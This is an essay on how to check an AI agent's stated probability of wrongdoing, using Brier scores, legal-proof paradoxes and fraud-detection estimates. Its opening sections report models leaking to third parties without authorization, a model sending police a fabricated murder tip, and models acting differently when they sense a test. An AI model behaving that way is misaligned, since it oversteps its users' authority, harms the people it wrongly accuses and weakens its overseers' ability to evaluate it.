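# Checking an AI's stated probability of wrongdoing when the truth is rarely known

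## What it means for an AI to be 90 percent sure of wrongdoing

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks such as reading files, searching a company's records and sending email. While working, it may come across signs of fraud, theft or bribery. It can state a probability that wrongdoing occurred, and a rule can use that probability to determine what happens next. Statisticians have established ways of checking a forecaster's probabilities, but these require finding out afterwards what was true. People seldom find out the truth about suspected wrongdoing inside organizations, so the agent's probabilities are hard to check.

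Suppose an AI agent keeps the accounts of a company that sells to local government. It finds eleven payments to a consultancy whose owner is the brother of a public purchasing official. No report, timesheet or email in the files suggests that the consultancy did any work. The agent writes that it is 90 percent sure that bribery is occurring. This figure is its *stated probability*, the number an AI gives for how likely it is that wrongdoing is occurring. Under a company rule, if the figure is 90 percent or above, the agent may write to the compliance office without telling the manager who gave it the task, since that manager may be the one paying the bribes. Below 90 percent, it must ask the manager first.

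The same files are also consistent with innocent explanations. The consultancy may have given its advice by telephone, or its reports may be in a folder that the agent cannot open. The agent assigns explanations like these a total probability of 10 percent, and the main question is whether that figure is right.

### Agents that report on their own initiative

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models act on such suspicions without being asked. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. An investigator model sets up a scenario and plays the user, and a judge model then scores the tested model's conduct on several dozen dimensions. These include whistleblowing, defined as "Unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing", and contact with third parties that the user has not authorized.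 The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, even where the scenario gives the model no opportunity for the behavior, so Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models. The scores do not measure how often an agent in the accounting case would write to somebody, or whether its suspicion was well founded, because the whistleblowing score concerns the leak.

In a footnote, the essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes an earlier Anthropic system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, that is more specific about when this happens. All the cases Anthropic had observed came from scenarios in which the model worked inside an organization engaged in "deliberate concealment of serious harm". Anthropic called the behavior unintended and advised against deploying these models where they have powerful tools and may see what a reasonable person could take for evidence of high-stakes institutional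 wrongdoing. An accounting agent with email access could easily end up in that position.

Staged tests are an uncertain guide to how models behave in real offices, partly because models notice them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of that model's audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The share for the earlier Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior, or even in which direction.

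Some writers would nonetheless let agents report under certain conditions. *AIs as Whistleblowers* drafts instructions for a model that list the probability and severity of the misconduct first among the factors to weigh before investigating or reporting, so the model's stated probability would help determine what it does. The essay also says that reports should match the evidence, and expresses concern that badly calibrated agents would send so many false alarms that reviewers miss the genuine ones. In one of its examples, an agent notices that someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases, with the note "remove flaky tests". This could be sabotage. The agent looks further, finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, and files no report.

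*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, but only within an institution that screens and verifies their reports. To pass screening, a claim must, among other things, be coherent and not be contradicted by highly reliable evidence. The accounting agent's claim would pass that check whether or not the consultancy did the work, since nothing in the files contradicts it. Investigators would then have to settle the matter, and the stated probability would be their main clue to how urgent the case is.

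A baseless report can also reach the authorities. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that one of Anthropic's models submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, though the model was not informing on an employer in that case.

### Calibration, counted on 100 files

*Calibration* is the property that, among all cases given a stated probability of 90 percent, wrongdoing is present in 90 percent, and likewise for every other figure the agent uses. Write q for the stated probability in a case, and Y for the truth of the case: 1 if wrongdoing is present, 0 if it is not. An agent is calibrated if, for every value p that it states,

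P(Y = 1 | q = p) = p

The left side is the share of cases with wrongdoing among those where the agent stated p. Testers estimate it by sorting many cases into groups with similar stated probabilities and finding the share of each group in which wrongdoing turned out to be present. They then compare that share with the group's stated probability. Each case therefore needs a *label*, the recorded answer (wrongdoing or not) against which testers score the stated probability.

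Suppose the accounting agent has read 100 supplier files, and an auditor who never makes mistakes has labelled each one. The agent gave only three different probabilities of wrongdoing.

| Stated probability | Files | Files with bribery | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

A *reliability diagram* plots this table, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated agent's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 10 and 50 percent do, but the point for 90 percent lies far below it, which shows overconfidence. Under the company's rule, the agent sends 20 reports. The managers who chose the 90 percent threshold expected about 2 of them to be false, but 8 are.

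A point on the diagonal is weak evidence that the agent judged individual files well, because calibration constrains only averages. If ten of the 20 files in the middle row were plainly corrupt and ten plainly clean, a careful reader could have sorted them perfectly. The agent's 50 percent would be badly wrong for each file, but the point would still be exactly on the diagonal.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, condenses the comparison into one number. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the label (1 or 0). Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. In the bottom row of the table, the 12 files with bribery add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the 8 without it add 0.9² = 0.81 each, which makes 6.6. The middle row contributes 20 × 0.25 = 5, and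 the top row contributes 6 × 0.81 + 54 × 0.01 = 5.4. The total is 17 over 100 files, so the Brier score is 0.170. If the agent had stated 60 percent for the files in the bottom row, that row would have contributed 4.8 and the score would have fallen to 0.152.

The improvement does not depend on these particular numbers. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. An agent whose evidence supports 60 percent will score worse, on average, if it says 90 percent to sound decisive.

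The remaining 0.152 is harder to interpret. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty in *ProbabilityBench* for log loss, another strictly proper rule. The score combines the forecaster's error with uncertainty that nobody could remove by reading the same material. A real case has only one label, which does not reveal the underlying probability. So a tester cannot tell how much of the 0.152 a better agent would have avoided and how much is due to files that contain little evidence.

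### Telling cases apart, and being right once

*Discrimination*, which is separate from calibration, is how well the stated probabilities separate cases with wrongdoing from cases without it, whatever the numbers are. If the agent had written 1, 2 and 3 percent instead of 10, 50 and 90, its discrimination would be the same because the files would still be in the same order, but its calibration would be ruined. An investigator with time for only 20 files needs discrimination, since only the order of the files matters. A company with a fixed 90 percent threshold needs calibration as well.

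An agent can also be calibrated with no discrimination at all. Bribery is present in 28 of the 100 files, so the *base rate*, the share of cases in a group in which wrongdoing is present, is 28 percent. An agent that stated 28 percent for every file would be perfectly calibrated over the 100. But its Brier score would be 0.202, worse than the overconfident agent's 0.170, and its estimates would not help anyone choose which supplier to look into. Dai and colleagues note the same weakness in their formal setting and add that such a forecaster need not be calibrated within subgroups. For example, it might state 28 percent for suppliers with a relative in public office, where the true share could be far higher.

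Neither property can be judged from a single case. Suppose a court later convicts the consultant of paying bribes. The agent pointed at a real crime, but the conviction would also fit a stated probability of 60 percent or 99 percent. Bribery is only one and a half times as likely to turn up if the correct figure was 90 percent as it is if the correct figure was 60 percent. An innocent explanation would not refute the agent either, because when a calibrated agent says 90 percent, an average of one in ten such cases turns out to be innocent. The 90 percent is a claim about how often such cases involve wrongdoing, so testing it requires many cases.

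### What a weather forecaster has

Weather forecasting is the standard example of calibration that people can check. Its great advantage is *outcome feedback*, which means that a forecaster learns afterwards whether it rained. For an agent like the accountant's, outcome feedback would mean learning afterwards, in each case, whether wrongdoing was present.

The US National Weather Service counts it as rain if at least a hundredth of an inch falls at the forecast location during the forecast period. A gauge measures the rainfall, so the outcome is known by the end of the period. The gauge records rain whether the forecaster said 5 percent or 95, and her forecast doesn't affect the weather. If she makes one forecast a day, she therefore has 365 labels after a year. If it rains on only 60 of the 100 days for which she said 90 percent, she can see this in her records and lower her future estimates.

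The accounting agent gets no comparable feedback. Months may pass before anyone examines the consultancy's books, and the agent may never learn the result. An accusation can also change what an investigation finds, because a supplier who learns of it may stop the payments or produce a backdated invoice for work nobody did. *AIs as Whistleblowers* asks agents to consider the risk of tipping off a wrongdoer for a similar reason.

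### Four premises

The difficulty can be put as an argument about what a test of calibration needs.

1. A test of calibration compares stated probabilities with the truth about the cases.
2. So each case must have a definite truth: either wrongdoing is occurring or it is not.
3. Somebody must find out that truth and record it as a label.
4. The cases with labels must be a fair sample of the cases in which people will rely on the stated probability.

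For rain, all of this holds well enough. For the eleven payments there is reason to doubt every step.

Calibration compares stated probabilities with the truth, which assumes that the agent's figure is a forecast of how often such judgments are right. But a person who says "I'm ninety percent sure" often means only "I'm very suspicious", and a language model that has learned from human writing may use the phrase in the same loose way. Even if the figure is a frequency, it must be a share of some group of cases, and the share could differ between supplier payments in general and payments to officials' relatives.

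There may also be no definite truth about whether wrongdoing occurred. Two lawyers can agree on every payment and every missing document and still disagree about whether the facts amount to bribery. *AIs as Whistleblowers* lists as an open question whether anyone can define a reasonable ground truth for "appropriate whistleblowing". That is even harder to define than a ground truth for wrongdoing, since an agent could be right about the bribery and still be wrong to report it.

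Even when there is a fact about whether wrongdoing occurred, it may never be discovered. If the consultancy is never prosecuted, it may have been innocent or it may have been careful enough not to get caught, so labeling the case "no wrongdoing" would be a guess.

The available labels are unlikely to be a fair sample. A company looks hardest at the suppliers its agent has accused, so it would learn something about the 20 files in the bottom row of the table but very little about the 60 in the top row. It would not know whether those 60 included 6 bribes or 20. Staged tests avoid this gap because the people who write a scenario can decide what happened in it and label every case. But Anthropic says that the simulated scenarios in its own audit do not come from the distribution of real deployments, and lists this as a blind spot. An agent could therefore be calibrated on invented suppliers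 and still be poorly calibrated on real ones.

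## What has to be true for wrongdoing to be occurring

Three things must be true for the eleven payments to be bribery. The consultancy must have done no work for the money, as appears to be the case. Somebody at the company must have meant the payments to influence the purchasing official. And the law must count such payments, made with that aim, as bribery. Deciding whether what happened breaks a rule is called the *legal characterization*.

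Suppose the agent assigns a probability to each part. It gives 0.95 to the payments being as they seem. If they are, it gives 0.8 to corrupt intent, because a manager might also pay a sham consultancy to siphon off company money. If both hold, it gives 0.85 to the law treating the result as bribery, since the money went to the official's brother and not to the official. The probability of the whole claim is the product:

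P(facts, intent and law) = P(facts) × P(intent | facts) × P(law | facts and intent) = 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one part given that the earlier parts are true, so the formula does not assume the parts are independent.

At 65 percent, the agent would have to ask the manager before writing to the compliance office. None of the three figures looks doubtful by itself, so the combined probability is easy to overstate. To reach 0.9 overall, three equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 0.965, the cube root of 0.9. In the accounting case, even certainty about the manager's intent would raise the combined probability only to 0.81 (0.95 × 0.85). More records could raise the first figure, and the manager's emails might raise the second. The third depends on statutes and rulings, so searching the company's files won't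 raise it.

The product of these probabilities covers only bribery. A manager who steals money through a sham consultancy commits a different offense. If such theft explains half the cases where the payments are a sham but nobody meant to influence the official, it adds 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10, bringing the probability of either kind of wrongdoing to about 0.74. The agent's figure, like any measurement of how much fraud there is, therefore depends on how broadly the company defines wrongdoing.

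### The conjunction paradox

Courts also have reason to multiply probabilities in this way, but they generally don't. In a civil case in common-law countries, the plaintiff must show that each element of the claim is more likely than not. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out in 1977 that this causes trouble if "more likely than not" means a probability above 0.5. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a plaintiff proves two independent claims with probability 0.7 each. Both pass the test, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the plaintiff's account as a whole is probably false.

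A company that copied the courts might let its agent report whenever facts, intent and law each reached 90 percent probability. If the three were independent, the probability of the whole claim could be as low as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. About 27 reports in 100 could then be false, when the managers expected 10.

The statistician Philip Dawid replied to Cohen that the problem disappears if courts measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim rather than how probable the claim becomes. The usual measure of support is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of each of the two claims from 0.5 to 0.7. The likelihood ratio for each claim is then 2.3. The probability that both are true rises from 0.25 to 0.49, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. So the evidence supports the pair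 more strongly than it supports either claim alone, as Dawid said.

But this doesn't always work. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak has shown that the combined likelihood ratio can be lower than the individual ones. If the evidence had raised the probability of the first claim to 0.99, its ratio would be 99, but the ratio for the pair would be only 6.8. Mortera and Dawid (2008) also explain in *Probability and Evidence* that a likelihood ratio depends on how one frames the hypotheses, and that converting it to a probability requires the prior odds. Calibration concerns the probability, so applying a 90 percent threshold requires this conversion however large the ratio is.

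*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) instead drops the 0.5 threshold and has the jury compare the plaintiff's story separately with each story that would clear the defendant. In Cheng's example, the plaintiff claims that the driver was speeding and that the crash caused the plaintiff's neck injury. If each claim independently has a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true is 0.49. The rival stories have probabilities of 0.21 (speeding, but an old injury), 0.21 (no speeding, but a new injury) and 0.09 (neither), so the plaintiff wins every comparison.

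Urbaniak objects that the probabilities of the rival stories add up to 0.51. Cheng answers that the jury has to settle on one account of what happened, so a defendant may say "I was not speeding", which covers every lawful speed, but may not say "either I was not speeding or the injury was old". That may be a good rule for deciding lawsuits, but it does not help a compliance office, where a report of wrongdoing is equally false whichever innocent explanation is correct.

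A newer reply has the same gap. Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, multiplies the odds of the two claims, (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) = 5.4, and finds for the plaintiff. But 5.4 is the ratio of 0.49, the probability that both claims are true, to 0.09, the probability that both are false. It leaves out the 0.42 probability that exactly one is true. Reading 5.4 as the odds that both are true would give a probability of 84 percent instead of 49. Lazic also doubts that anyone needs to compute the joint probability, since the law only requires each claim to meet the standard. That may be right for courts, but the company's rule applies to the claims taken together.

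The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo reject the multiplication. In their theory, relative plausibility, jurors compare complete explanations by their coherence, simplicity and fit with the evidence. In *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, Di Bello (2019) describes how this deals with the paradox. The plaintiff offers one explanation that, if true, makes every element true, and wins only if it is more plausible than the defendant's. Di Bello shows that a probabilist can do the same by weighing each piece of evidence against the whole explanation, but warns that the two approaches succeed or fail together.

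Schwartz and Sober object that relative plausibility does not avoid the conjunction problem. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, agrees that the problem affects both theories but does not think it seriously threatens accuracy. No story can be more probable than its least probable part, so an agent that judges the bribery story as a whole and says 90 percent is committed to at least 90 percent for the legal step as well. The holistic school is still right that evidence should not be divided up too neatly. For example, the missing reports make it more likely both that the payments were a sham and that somebody had a reason to hide their purpose.

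### Four things that could make the legal step true

Probabilists who write about trials often set the legal question aside. In a footnote, *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak, 2018) limits "guilt" to the question of fact, whether the defendant committed a certain act. This makes the mathematics simpler, since the consultancy either did the work or did not. The agent's 0.85 for the law is harder to interpret, because it could be the probability of at least four different things.

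One candidate is what a court would hold. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law in *The Path of the Law* (1897) as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On that definition, the 0.85 is a forecast that a court, given these facts, would find bribery. This is the most like a rain forecast of the four candidates, because courts do issue rulings that the forecast can be checked against. However, the forecast has to specify which court and at what stage. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) stresses that legal outcomes depend on procedure and can be reversed, so an agent could be right about the trial and wrong after the appeal.

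Another possible standard is what the law requires, whether or not any court says so. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases have a right answer in principle, which lawyers can find by interpreting the law in the way that best justifies it. On this view a court can get the law wrong, and an agent that disagreed with the court can be correct. But nobody can look up the right answer to check. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also raises the objection that telling judges to follow a theory of justice is empty advice unless people can agree on what justice means, which philosophers never have.

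The legal step could also count as true if most qualified lawyers would say it is. This standard is practical because a tester can ask them, but lawyers do not always agree. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hard legal question as one on which competent experts are likely to disagree, so no answer can be treated as uncontroversially true. To find such questions, the study uses appeals in which at least one judge dissented.

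Finally, the standard could be a written policy. Suppose the company forbids payments to relatives of public officials unless the compliance office has approved them in writing. Intent and bribery law then no longer matter. If the agent assigns 0.98 to the owner being the official's brother and 0.95 to nobody having approved the payments, the probability of a breach is 0.93. On the same evidence, the probability of bribery was 0.65. The agent may therefore write to the compliance office if "wrongdoing" means a breach of policy, but must ask the manager first if it means a crime.

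### A case in which the four diverge

A hypothetical statute makes it a crime to give "an advantage to an official" in return for a favor. A company hoping to win a contract paid the consultancy of an official's brother for no work, and the official received none of the money. Everyone agrees on these facts, but they disagree about whether an advantage to the official's brother counts.

The local court has twice read the phrase literally and acquitted, so it would probably acquit again. Courts elsewhere in the country have ruled the other way, and most lawyers agree with them. A follower of Dworkin could argue that the local rulings are mistakes, because bribery law exists to stop people from buying official decisions and this payment was an attempt to buy one. Others could reply that criminal statutes should not be applied beyond their wording. The company's policy forbids the payments outright.

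Suppose the company has 100 files of this kind. They differ in how close the relative was, whether the official shared the money and whether the compliance office approved the payment. The agent states a probability of 90 percent for each file. The counts below are also invented, and nobody could make the second count in practice.

| What makes the claim true | Files in which it is true | Brier score of the agent |
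|---|---|---|
| A local court would convict | 30 | 0.57 |
| The law, correctly interpreted, forbids it | 60 | 0.33 |
| Most qualified lawyers would call it bribery | 70 | 0.25 |
| The payment breaches the written policy | 90 | 0.09 |

The agent has made no mistake about the facts, yet its 90 percent is calibrated if the target is the policy and far too high if the target is the court. If it had stated 30 percent throughout, it would have been calibrated for the court and far too cautious for the policy. The question of whether its 90 percent is calibrated has no answer unless somebody has specified the target.

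Files that share a legal question cause a further problem. Suppose all 100 files depended only on whether a brother counts. The agent could reasonably give 0.85 to the legal step in each, but a single ruling by the country's highest court would settle that step for every file, and the law would then treat the payment as bribery in either all of them or none. A fair test of the legal step therefore needs many different legal questions, and adding more files about brothers would not help.

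### Probabilities where the law is unsettled

A probability of wrongdoing may not make sense if the law has no answer yet. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason for this doubt in *The Concept of Law* (1961). As *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarizes it, a general rule has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt. A rule of "no vehicles in the park" clearly covers cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Hart thought judges have to use discretion in these uncertain cases.

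If Hart is right, a case in the penumbra has no correct legal answer until a court rules on it, so a probability of "this is bribery" can't be right or wrong before then. The agent could still state a probability, but it would be a prediction of the ruling, as Holmes would have it, rather than a judgment about the law. On Dworkin's view, a correct answer already exists and the original probability is a degree of belief in it, but nobody can ever score that probability.

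It is hard to say how often the law is indeterminate, and *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) calls the evidence thin. It cites scholars who consider legal indeterminacy real but moderate. Judges tend to report that only a small minority of their cases are hard, but economic models of litigation predict that most cases reaching trial are hard, since parties to an easy case should settle first.

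Language models can make a doubtful case look clear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, consulted ChatGPT about the word. The model gave an unqualified yes when asked whether the installation counts, but gave the opposite answer to other prompts. An agent that did this with the bribery statute would set the third factor to 1 or 0, and its total would switch between 76 percent and 0.

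Splitting the legal step into three outcomes would be more informative. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 that the law clearly treats such payments as bribery, 0.3 that the question is unsettled, and 0.1 that the payments are clearly lawful. Since facts and intent together have a probability of 0.76, the agent would report a 46 percent chance of clear bribery and a 23 percent chance of conduct whose legal status is open. A compliance officer would probably want to know both, since only the second calls for a lawyer's opinion on the statute.

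Testers of legal AI have begun to allow for such cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes the label "unsettled" for claims on which reasonable authorities conflict or no controlling authority exists. It adds that a legal argument can be warranted even if it loses, as long as the system presents it as an argument and discloses contrary authority. By that standard, the agent could properly report a good case that bribery occurred, even if the local court later acquits.

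A more common approach is to leave such cases out. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested how well models classify the way later decisions treat a precedent, using an expert's earlier annotations. It excluded citations on which reasonable experts might disagree. Where the expert had found several labels acceptable, as in 46 of the final 239 citations, any of them counted as correct. This makes sense for building a reliable answer key, but a calibration test on such a set would provide little evidence about the agent's accusations in borderline cases, where its legal judgment is most likely to fail.

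### Two annotators and 1,015 passages

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) measured how often trained people disagree about the law when they have the facts. They asked whether passages from French civil court decisions applied particular articles of the Civil Code without naming them. Software first matched passages with similar articles, which produced 40,566 candidate pairs. OpenAI's model o3, told to say no when in doubt, accepted 4,206 of them. One of the researchers then picked 1,015 of those that covered a wide range of articles.

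Two annotators with training in French civil law labeled all 1,015 pairs independently. They disagreed on 339, or 33.4 percent, and a third annotator decided those. In 43.4 percent of the disputed pairs, the third annotator found that the passage only stated facts or a party's claims, with no legal reasoning by the court. The researchers compare this to Hart's penumbra, the borderline cases where a court has to examine the facts closely to decide whether a rule applies. In such cases, the court's application of the rule can read like a finding of fact.

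The choice of annotator changed the base rate. One annotator answered yes for 50 percent of the pairs and the other for 67 percent. After the third annotator's decisions, the final figure was 44 percent. If a model had stated 50 percent for every pair, its probabilities would have been calibrated against the first annotator's labels, too low for the second's, and too high for the final ones.

Models also did worse on the disputed pairs. The best combination of models had a calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.30 on disputed pairs and 0.15 on the others, and it was no less confident where the experts disagreed. If an accounting agent behaves similarly, its stated probabilities will be least reliable in the cases lawyers would dispute most.

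The study is only indirect evidence about wrongdoing. The annotators judged what a court had done, mostly in disputes over contracts and other obligations, and nobody asked them whether a person had committed an offense. The pairs were hard by design, so the disagreement rate of about a third doesn't apply to legal questions in general. In a control sample of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the same two annotators disagreed on only two. One annotator gave the yes answer in 256 of the 339 disagreements, so part of the disagreement may come from that person reading the instructions more generously, and clearer instructions might have reduced it. Floro and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the remaining difficulty is real legal ambiguity.

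It does show that the legal step can be uncertain even when little else is. The annotators had the passage and the article, and did not have to guess at missing invoices or anybody's motives. The selection for difficulty may even make the comparison closer, because an agent reports the files it judges to be bribery, just as o3 forwarded the passages it judged to be applications of an article, and borderline cases are likely to be overrepresented in both.

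### Unethical but lawful

Some conduct is wrong without breaking any law. Suppose the country had no rule against paying officials' relatives and the company disclosed every payment to the brother. No court would convict, but many people would still think the company was buying influence. Similarly, a lender might steer confused elderly customers toward its most expensive legal loan. Anthropic's definition of whistleblowing refers to exposing "wrongdoing" and doesn't require the conduct to be illegal, so an agent could reasonably take the word to cover both legal and illegal conduct.

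If it does, none of the four candidates is enough, and the claim also needs a moral standard, which people may dispute even when they agree on every fact and every statute. Conversely, a company that renews a harmless permit two days late breaks the law, but an agent that counted this as wrongdoing could be perfectly calibrated at 99 percent and still send reports that nobody needs.

A company can avoid some of this by asking the AI for two separate probabilities, one that the law was broken and one that the company's own code of conduct was broken, and by listing in the code the lawful practices it considers unacceptable. The second probability is then easier to check, though words like "appropriate" and "excessive" in the code still leave some cases unclear. The larger risk is that a wrongdoer may help write the code. A manager who is paying bribes through a consultancy, for example, has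 a reason to keep the rules on consultants vague.

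## Why true outcomes are rarely learned, and how those that are learned mislead

A company can define wrongdoing precisely and still never learn whether it happened. Suppose the accounting agent's report about the eleven payments reaches a compliance officer. She may have thirty other reports to read, or the manager may give her a plausible explanation. If she opens no inquiry, the case ends without a finding. If she opens one, her investigator can read the company's emails but usually can't compel the consultancy to hand over its bank statements. He may conclude that the payments lack documentation, which would be true whether they were bribes or fees for honest advice given by telephone.

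If the evidence is strong, the company may dismiss the manager, who signs a confidentiality agreement and admits nothing. It may not tell the police. A prosecutor who hears of the case may decline it because the sums are small, and if she brings charges, the company may settle. Few cases reach a verdict, and even an acquittal is weak evidence of innocence. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a criminal court that thought bribery 80 percent likely would have to acquit.

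The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in their 2023 estimate of how much corporate fraud stays hidden, describe how American securities cases also tend to end without establishing guilt. Companies facing action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, typically neither admit nor deny guilt. Shareholders' fraud suits settle before a verdict, partly because directors' insurance does not cover executives convicted in court. A lack of SEC action is also weak evidence of innocence, since the SEC failed to act on six substantive complaints about the fraudulent fund manager Bernard Madoff.

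Budgets also affect how much wrongdoing investigators find. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), lost about 27 percent of its examination and collection staff in fiscal year 2025 and opened about 30 percent fewer audits of individuals, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). Even if taxpayers were no more honest than before, a fraud-predicting program scored against the frauds that audits uncovered would have looked more overconfident in 2025 than in 2024.

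### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

The *detection likelihood* is the share of actual wrongdoing that is ever discovered. If it were known, the total amount of fraud would follow from the amount that came to light:

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) / P(caught | fraud)

Public records give the rate of detected fraud. Dividing that rate by the likelihood of detection gives the total rate of fraud, but estimating the likelihood seems to require a count of the frauds that nobody found.

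Dyck, Morse and Zingales got around this problem with a natural experiment, in which similar groups happen to be treated differently. In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke late that year, Andersen collapsed and its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to fear taking on another company like Enron. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, also searched Andersen's former clients for other scandals.

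The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that came to light between November 30, 2001 and the end of 2003 but had begun before that period, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

The calculation assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups and that the scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. If f is the share of companies committing fraud and d is the normal detection likelihood, then the share exposed is d × f among other companies and f among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first by the second gives d. If 4 percent of other companies and 12 percent of Andersen's former clients had a fraud exposed, the normal detection likelihood would be a third.

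The estimates depend on what counts as fraud.

| Measure | Cases that came to light | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors detected | 21 | 0.29 |
| Accounting restatements, without clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud in shareholder suits | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 0.52 |

Pooling the first two measures gives the economists' best estimate, 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. They prefer these two because new auditors are well placed to find false accounts. A new auditor would be much less likely to discover price fixing by an auction house, which counts as securities fraud if the house conceals it from shareholders.

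Several checks support the first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. From 1998 to 2000, they were no more likely to be offenders on eight measures of fraud. From 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, frauds came out at similar rates in both groups. The second assumption, that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud among former Andersen clients, is probably false, which would make the estimated detection likelihood of 0.33 too high. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of that fraud, the likelihood would be 0.26. The economists therefore treat 0.33 as an upper bound.

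In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came out. Dividing by 0.33 puts the true share at about 10 percent, with an interval from 7 to 14. For misreported accounts, the same division raises 13.5 percent to 41 percent, with an interval from 30 to 55. Using the 0.47 that the economists found for securities fraud itself would lower the securities fraud estimate from 10 percent to about 7.

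These are counts of alleged fraud. Fraud in law requires intent, which nobody proved because the cases settled before a verdict. So even where wrongdoing "came to light", the labels don't settle whether it was legally fraud, and a restatement need not involve any allegation of fraud. Other methods give very different answers. The economists cite a 2018 model by Zakolyukina in which 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and the likelihood of detection is only 0.06. For bribery through a consultancy, the likelihood of detection may well be lower than 0.33, because such payments have no obvious victim to complain and no short sellers looking for them.

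### A calibrated agent that looks wrong

Suppose the accounting agent is perfectly calibrated and has rated 1,000 files at 90 percent, so 900 of them contain wrongdoing. If people discover a third of those cases, they confirm 300. A company that records every other file as "no wrongdoing" will calculate that the agent was right 30 percent of the time. Its managers might reasonably tell the agent to state 30 percent in such cases, and the company's rule would then stop it from reporting them to the compliance office.

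The observed share of cases with wrongdoing is the true share multiplied by the chance that wrongdoing is detected, so we can't work out either one from the observed share alone. For example, if an AI gives each case a 90 percent probability of wrongdoing and people discover wrongdoing in 30 percent of the cases, the AI could be right and people could be discovering a third of the wrongdoing. The true share could also be 50 percent, with people discovering 60 percent of the wrongdoing.

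Dividing by the detection likelihood solves this only if the likelihood is accurate. With an observed share of 30 percent, the top of the economists' interval, 0.45, implies a true share of 67 percent, while the bottom, 0.24, implies 125 percent, which is impossible. The correction therefore shows only that the true share is at least 67 percent, and even that assumes a figure from securities fraud applies here.

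Dividing by a single average discovery rate is also wrong if some wrongdoing is easier to discover. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for data in which only some positive cases are labeled and the chance of a label varies by case. In its example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on money and on how bad the symptoms are. Similarly, a manager who discusses a bribe by email is easier to catch than one who arranges it over dinner. If the agent gives its highest probabilities to careless bribers, wrongdoing in those files is discovered more often than average, so dividing by the average rate would make the agent look better than it is.

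### From 30 to 96 percent

Suppose the company keeps more careful records, in which investigators have confirmed wrongdoing in 300 of the 1,000 files, cleared 40, and never settled the other 660. The true share of files involving wrongdoing could be anywhere from 30 percent, if none of the unresolved files involves it, to 96 percent, if all of them do. Collecting 10,000 files in the same proportions would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of files that nobody resolved.

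Dropping the unresolved files can give a misleading picture of the agent's calibration, because two companies could have these same records when the truth about their files is very different. Wrongdoing was present in 300 of the 340 resolved files, or 88 percent, so the agent looks almost perfectly calibrated on those.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Files with wrongdoing | 900 | 500 |
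| Confirmed | 300 (33%) | 300 (60%) |
| Files without wrongdoing | 100 | 500 |
| Cleared | 40 (40%) | 40 (8%) |

Company B's pattern is plausible. One careless email can confirm a bribe, but clearing the consultancy requires evidence that it did the work, and there is little of that when the advice was given by telephone.

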